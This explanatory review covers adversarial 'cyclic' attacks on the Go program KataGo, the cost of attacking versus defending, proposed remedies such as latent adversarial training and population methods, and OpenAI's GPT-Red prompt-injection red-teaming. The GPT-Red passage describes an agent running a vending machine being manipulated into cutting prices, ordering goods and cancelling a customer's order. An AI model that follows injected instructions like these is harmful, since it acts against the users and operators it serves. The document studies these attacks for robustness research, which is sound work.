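Tseng and colleagues count 282 GPU-days for training the victims in the nine-round experiment and 5,114 for training the adversaries, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The real ratio was slightly higher, because the first adversary used 703 GPU-days due to a poor configuration and they count only the 238 they estimate it should have needed.

The adversaries used more compute than the victims mostly because they trained for 3,587 million steps, 14 times as many as the victims' 256 million. Each million steps took an adversary about 1.4 GPU-days and a victim about 1.1. A victim already plays Go extremely well and has to correct its play against one opponent, whose games provide all the examples of the mistake it needs. An adversary has to find an attack that works, and at the start it often loses nearly every game.

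On average, a round took 31 GPU-days for the victim and 568 for the adversary. At that rate, a hundred attacks would take 56,800 GPU-days, more than two and a half times the compute used to train the 2022 network. Reducing the compute needed for the defence would hardly help. Even if training the victims had taken none, the total of 5,396 GPU-days would have been enough for only nine attacks. If finding attacks had taken a tenth as much compute, it would have been enough for about 61 rounds. Each adversary also tends to converge on one kind of ring, so the number of attacks a defender can run limits the variety of rings the victim is trained on.

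Tseng and colleagues conclude that their results suggest an offence-defence balance that favours attackers. The term comes from the study of war and describes whether attacking or defending is easier. A defender who wants to be ready before anyone attacks has to find the attacks as well as answer them, while an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. The 18 to 1 ratio therefore does not show that defenders have the advantage, even though answering an attack took far fewer resources than finding it.

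The claim is well supported for seeded training, where the big adversary needed only a short retraining to beat the May 2024 network. The evidence for v9 is mixed, because only a9 did well at high search, and an outsider could not have trained a9. Nobody has shown that an outsider could reliably beat v9 at high search with modest compute.

The threat model also favours the attacker, because the victim is frozen and cannot respond. The attacker has the advantage in most of the cases tested, but the experiments do not show whether it would keep that advantage against a defender that could respond. They also do not measure how fast the resources needed for an attack rise as the defender uses more, the kind of measurement Wang and colleagues called for in 2023.

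### The proposed remedies

Because a fixed attack is so easy to defend against, Tseng and colleagues think training on enough different attacks might fully protect a Go program. They propose finding attacks faster and learning more from each one. Tseng's and Wang's groups also name several other methods, but their papers don't test any of them on a Go program.

To find attacks faster, Wang and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the outcome of the victim's search directly instead of simulating it. This would help most against victims that use many visits, since simulating them takes the most computation, but the adversary would still have to play its training games against the real victim.

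Relaxed adversarial training, which Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger described in 2019, makes the attacker's task easier by letting the attacker describe a kind of situation in which the program would fail, instead of producing an actual example. For Go, the description might be a ring with few liberties and a living group inside, without the hundred moves that lead to it. Wu's seeded positions already save the attacker some of those moves, since they start with the attack under way. The method is hard to apply because someone must be able to tell from a description alone whether the program would fail.

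Latent adversarial training changes the network's internal activations and leaves the board as it is. The defender has the weights, so it can calculate which small change would most disturb the network's judgement and train the network to judge correctly despite it. This takes far less computation than playing out a new attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest in *Beyond the Board* that this method might help programs generalise from adversarial data. The channels that react to rings would be a natural place to try it. But a change to the activations may not correspond to any position that can occur in a game, and learning to resist such changes might not help the network judge real rings.

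Methods that train a population of players address the lack of variety in self-play. One such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing set of strategies. At each step, it scores the strategies against each other, finds an equilibrium mixture of them, and trains a new strategy to beat that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, it might start with rock and add paper. The equilibrium for those two is to play paper every time, so it adds scissors. The equilibrium is then to play each move a third of the time, which no strategy can beat on average. DeepMind trained its StarCraft II program AlphaStar with a related method, a league of players in which some trained specifically to exploit others.

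A Go program trained this way from the start would face opponents trained to exploit its mistakes before its style of play had settled, so a population is the most direct answer to the problem Tseng and colleagues describe. It would still take computation to train the attacks, because each new strategy that beats the mixture is one. The nine-round experiment already resembled a small population on the victims' side, since their training data kept the games against all earlier adversaries. Wang and colleagues expect that population methods may be more robust than self-play but need more computation.

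Other methods are designed to reach an equilibrium directly. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks how much better each alternative decision would have done and shifts play towards the better ones. Programs using it have beaten professional poker players, but the method scales badly to games with very many positions. DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, penalises the learner for moving too far from a reference strategy, which reduces the cycling that can occur in ordinary self-play. Once play settles, the new strategy becomes the reference, and the process repeats. Stratego's game tree is about $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so size alone need not prevent this method from being used for Go.

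It is less clear that DeepNash's method would fix errors in judging rings. Its theoretical guarantees apply to learning that represents every situation exactly, but a neural network has to generalise. DeepNash also learns by playing itself. If rings stayed rare in its games and the network still judged them by a rule that works for other groups, damping the cycles would not correct the error.

The last proposal changes the threat model by letting a program update while people are using it, or by having its operator watch for a player who keeps returning to similar positions in search of a weakness. This would take advantage of the 18 to 1 ratio, since learning a defence takes much less compute than finding a new attack. In the nine rounds, the victims needed between 8 and 85 GPU-days to learn a defence, so an operator who noticed an attack early could respond long before an attacker with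 the usual amount of compute had found a replacement. KataGo's developers already do something similar over months when they add newly reported positions to its training. But the defence depends on seeing the attacker practise. Anyone can download KataGo's weights and train an adversary against a private copy, and the developers would see none of those games until the attack was ready.

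## What this implies for reliability in other capable systems

Tseng and colleagues use the failed repairs to argue about AI systems in general. Their argument has three steps:

1. Go offers unusually good conditions for robustness. The programs are far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, the game is adversarial by nature, and playing well does not conflict with resisting attack.
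2. Even under these conditions, three simple defences failed.
3. Robustness in other fields will therefore take dedicated work. Developers cannot expect it to follow from better average performance and a few simple defences.

Part of the conclusion holds without step 1, because KataGo is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable system is always robust. The prediction about other fields does depend on step 1, since it assumes those fields are harder than Go. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo on similar grounds. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too.

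### How favourable Go is

KataGo's lead over people is the most striking of these advantages, but it may not help. The weak checkpoint 39 resisted the finished cyclic adversary better than the 2022 network did, and the small networks that Tseng and colleagues trained became easier for the original adversary to beat as they got better at Go. If skill gives no protection against rings, this lead does not make Go a favourable case. However, these results also directly support the claim that step 3 depends on, that a system can gain skill without becoming more robust.

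Go is easier to defend than a language model mainly because its rules define every possible input exactly, which is why the pass-alive repair could rule out a whole type of loss against every opponent. A language model that works with web pages, emails and files can receive hostile text through any of them, and no exact rule separates hostile text from the rest. Go's limited set of moves helps less, because the possible inputs are too numerous to check exhaustively in either case. An adversary that makes 150 moves in a game, with about 200 options each time, can choose among roughly $200^{150} \approx 10^{345}$ sequences, and a message of 100 word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{500}$ possible versions.

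In Go, robustness and ordinary strength do not conflict in principle, because a perfect player would be as strong and as robust as possible. An image classifier, by contrast, may have to ignore details that help it with ordinary pictures because an attacker can easily change them. Even in Go, the nine rounds of defence reduced ordinary strength somewhat in practice, since the 2022 network beats v9 in 66 percent of games at equal search.

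A study outside games found a larger conflict between robustness and ordinary performance. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a controller for two simulated wind turbines against an adversary that falsified its sensor readings. In their most successful method, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. Some of these controllers did badly when the readings were accurate, although later ones recovered. The best one produced 7.9 percent more power than standard operation in its worst test, while other controllers in the comparison lost as much as 39 percent. But the tests used adversaries from the study's own training runs, and the researchers doubt that any of their three methods would ever settle on a stable result.

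Tseng and colleagues knew what they had to defend against, which they name as another advantage of Go and which is perhaps the best supported. The cyclic attack is consistent enough for a person to recognise it and explain the defence to a novice. Developers of other systems often have to find out first what the failure looks like.

### Whether self-play makes Go a special case

Go is adversarial, so a program's training opponent is always trying to beat it. Wang and colleagues expected that self-play had already found the easy exploits and made KataGo immune to them. Few other systems face an opponent throughout their ordinary training.

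In self-play, a program's opponent is a copy of itself and shares its blind spots. In the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang says some multi-agent learning researchers consider it "textbook level material" that naive self-play can leave a player exploitable. If they are right, Go programs were likely to have such weaknesses, and the attacks are weaker evidence about systems that learn in other ways. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest attacking strong programs in other games and settings to find out.

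The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games also misjudged rings, so self-play is not necessary for this weakness. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models, which mostly learn from data that people produced, also fail badly on adversarial inputs. This makes self-play an implausible explanation for adversarial weaknesses in general. But the weaknesses may still have different causes, and a repair that fails in Go may work for a language model. A language model has seen text by millions of authors with different aims, while KataGo has mostly seen games between copies of itself. The Go results apply most directly to systems that produce much of their own training data.

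### Small budgets for defence

The networks that Wang and colleagues attacked were not trained to be robust, and the later defences used little compute. Only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games started from ring positions. In the nine-round experiment, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, about 1.3 percent of the 21,681 that Tseng and colleagues estimate for training the 2022 network. No one has trained a Go program on KataGo's scale with robustness as a main goal from the start. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make attacks on KataGo impractical, and the later experiments do not rule this out.

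This objection limits what the experiments can show, but it barely weakens the conclusion. If robustness needs a large budget of its own, then Tseng and colleagues are right that it does not come automatically with skill. They also accept that robust Go programs may be possible, though probably only with significant design changes.

The size of the adversarial training budget still matters in practice. KataGo's developers had little reason to spend more, since a lost game of Go harms nobody and most users want a strong partner for normal play. A company whose product handles money or private data has much more to lose. It could pay for ten times as much adversarial training if that were enough, but no budget would be large enough if new attacks kept appearing and each required its own repair. The Go experiments were too small to show which is true.

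### A victim that cannot respond

The adversaries could also query a frozen network without limit. At 600 visits per move, about half of which query the victim's network, an adversary that makes 150 moves uses about 45,000 queries per game. A hundred thousand training games would take about 4.5 billion queries. A company that runs a model on its own servers could notice this traffic, limit it, or change the model before the attack was ready.

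Wang and colleagues assume that the victim is frozen, and they defend this as the common case because developers often train a model once and then deploy it with fixed weights. If the weights are secret, an attacker can't practise on a private copy but may be able to practise on a similar system, as Pelrine did when he learned the cyclic attack from games against KataGo and used it against Leela Zero.

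Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case with language models in *GPT-Red*. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. The researchers had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. They first gave it a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, so monitoring the real machine would not have revealed the practice. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a product worth more than 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

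Updates also tend to come after a failure. That is acceptable in Go, where the program only loses a game and its developers add the position to the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures could be disastrous in automated trading or self-driving vehicles. All copies of a network share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one could work on many before the developers respond. Monitoring and updating therefore protect a system best when attackers can practise only on the deployed system and a single failure does limited harm.

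### What a clean test record shows

Developers usually judge a system by testing it in many situations and counting the failures. KataGo's May 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions, shows how little a test with no failures can mean. Here are three tests of it, with 95 percent intervals for the true share of games lost.

| Opponent | Network's visits | Games lost | Share lost | 95% interval |
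|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary | 11 | 119 of 2,050 | 5.8% | 4.8 to 6.9% |
| Original cyclic adversary | 32 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0 to 7.1% |
| Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 188 of 400 | 47% | 42 to 52% |

The upper limit in the middle row comes from a short calculation. If the network loses each game with probability $p$, it gets through 50 games without a loss with probability $(1-p)^{50}$. The interval includes every value of $p$ for which this probability is at least 2.5 percent. Solving

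$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.025$$

gives $p \approx 0.071$. A network that loses one game in fourteen could therefore still produce this clean record, though only with some luck. A network that loses one game in a hundred would produce it about 60 percent of the time.

The clean record is not even strong evidence that the network was safer at 32 visits than at 11. A network with a true loss rate of 5.8 percent would win 50 games in a row about 5 percent of the time. The network would have to win 368 games without a loss to bring the upper limit on its loss rate below 1 percent, and 3,688 to bring it below 0.1 percent. The calculation also treats the games as independent, but 50 games provide less information if an adversary follows nearly the same plan every time.

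More games of the same kind would not have predicted the third result, in which the retrained adversary won 47 percent of its games even though the network used 128 times as many visits as in the clean test. This does not contradict the clean test, because that test's interval covers only chance variation in games against one opponent at one setting.

### Training against a search for catastrophes

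Paul Christiano's *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) is about systems that must never behave catastrophically, even in rare situations that ordinary tests would miss. One approach he considers is to train against an adversary that looks for such situations. The process has four parts:

1. The adversary finds a situation in which the system would behave catastrophically.
2. An overseer recognises the behaviour as catastrophic.
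3. Training corrects it.
4. The system generalises, so it also behaves acceptably in similar situations that the adversary did not find.

Finding attacks on Go programs took so much computation that the defender in the nine-round experiment faced only nine attacks. A developer who wants to prevent every catastrophe would need to find many more. The developer also could not conclude from a failed search that none were left, since some of the Go adversaries apparently did poorly only because their training got stuck.

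Generalisation was even worse. After training on many rings of stones, the programs still lost to rings that differed in ways a person would consider unimportant. If they had generalised as a person does, the defender would have needed only a few examples, and the difficulty of finding attacks would have mattered much less.

Correcting a known failure was relatively easy, but the correction was rarely complete. The victim programs usually still lost a few percent of games to the adversary they had just trained against. Although that is a good result for a Go program, it is a bad one for a system that must never fail. If an attack succeeds 2 percent of the time and the attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 percent.

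A lost game of Go is obvious, and a computer can score it instantly, so the experiments do not test whether an overseer can recognise a failure. Only the pass attack led to a dispute over whether a loss should count, and that was about the scoring rules. In other fields, harmful advice can look helpful, and reviewers can miss a flaw in a computer program. An overseer who approved such behaviour would teach the system to repeat it. Failures are also easy to stage in Go, because an adversary can just play the game. Nobody can stage a real disaster to see how a system behaves. This is one reason for relaxed adversarial training, which replaces the situation with a description of it.

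Christiano's approach could therefore work less well in other systems than it did in Go. It could also work better, if those systems generalise more readily from the failures they train on. Language models are the obvious systems to test, because they already generalise across a wide range of tasks.

### Attackers and defenders at scale

OpenAI's work on GPT-Red deals mainly with prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a web page, email or file to make a language model act against its user's wishes. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it alongside a varied group of defenders. The attacker earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and a defender earns one for resisting while still completing its original task, so a defender cannot succeed by refusing everything. The researchers call this self-play, although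 it resembles the nine-round Go experiment more than KataGo's ordinary training.

GPT-Red's training differed from the Go experiment in its scale and its use of many defenders. It took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest publicly described safety training run. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as each Go adversary settled on one kind of ring. With many defenders, it learned to look for the particular weaknesses of each.

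Some evidence suggests that greater capability alone does not make a language model robust. GPT-Red reliably found working attacks against OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.1, which had substantial robustness training but none against such strong automated attackers, resisted only 5.2 percent of one difficult class of attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9 percent. GPT-5.6 is also more capable, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of capability from that of training. A smaller experiment, which comes closer to doing so, trained models against three kinds of attacker. The models that faced an attacker that kept learning became the most robust, so the kind of training matters a good deal. The experiment did not compare models of different sizes with the same robustness training, which would be needed to measure the effect of scale.

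Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks that they had kept out of its training.

| What GPT-5.6 faced | Result |
|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weaker half | Resisted more than 50% |
| New sets of tasks, including a whole field (coding with software tools) absent from its robustness training | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% in the best of these held-out tests |
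| GPT-Red, free to query the model and revise its attacks | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition | Resisted all, after the correction of one grading error |

These results are stronger evidence of generalisation than anything in the Go experiments. The Go victims failed against slightly different rings, while GPT-5.6 resisted many attacks stronger than those it had trained on, and did so in unfamiliar kinds of work. The tests also left out the extra protections used in OpenAI's products, so real attackers might succeed less often. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and failures are harder to recognise here than in Go, as the grading error showed.

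The 4 percent is an average, so the risk from repeated attempts depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If every task had a 4 percent risk on each independent attempt, an attacker who tried 25 times would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. If instead the attacks always worked on 4 percent of tasks and never on the others, more attempts would not help.

None of these tests involved training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. The human attacks were fixed before the model existed. GPT-Red could invent new attacks during the test, but it had learned how to attack from earlier models and did not learn from GPT-5.6 between tasks. The original cyclic adversary had also not yet trained against KataGo's May 2023 network when it lost all 50 games to it. GPT-Red's test is harder to pass, because GPT-Red can study a failed attempt and try a different approach,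 while the Go adversary mostly used its queries to predict KataGo's next replies.

Two of the researchers' findings suggest that retraining the attacker against GPT-5.6 could change the results. When they trained an attacker without letting the defenders learn, it did better against the defender it trained on and worse against others. The tests of GPT-5.6 included no such specialist. OpenAI had also been training its models on attacks by GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, but GPT-Red, which trained against several of these models, still broke them. The Go programs likewise lost to new attackers after training against earlier ones.

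In a direct test, researchers would freeze GPT-5.6 and keep training GPT-Red against it alone. They would also train some attackers from other starting points, in case GPT-Red had become stuck on familiar methods. They would report how often each attacker succeeded after a given amount of training, then repeat the test on the next model. If the attackers needed much more computation with each new model to reach the same success rate, that would be evidence of growing robustness, which the Go experiments never produced. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training stronger attackers against their newer models, so they may soon have most of the data this test needs.
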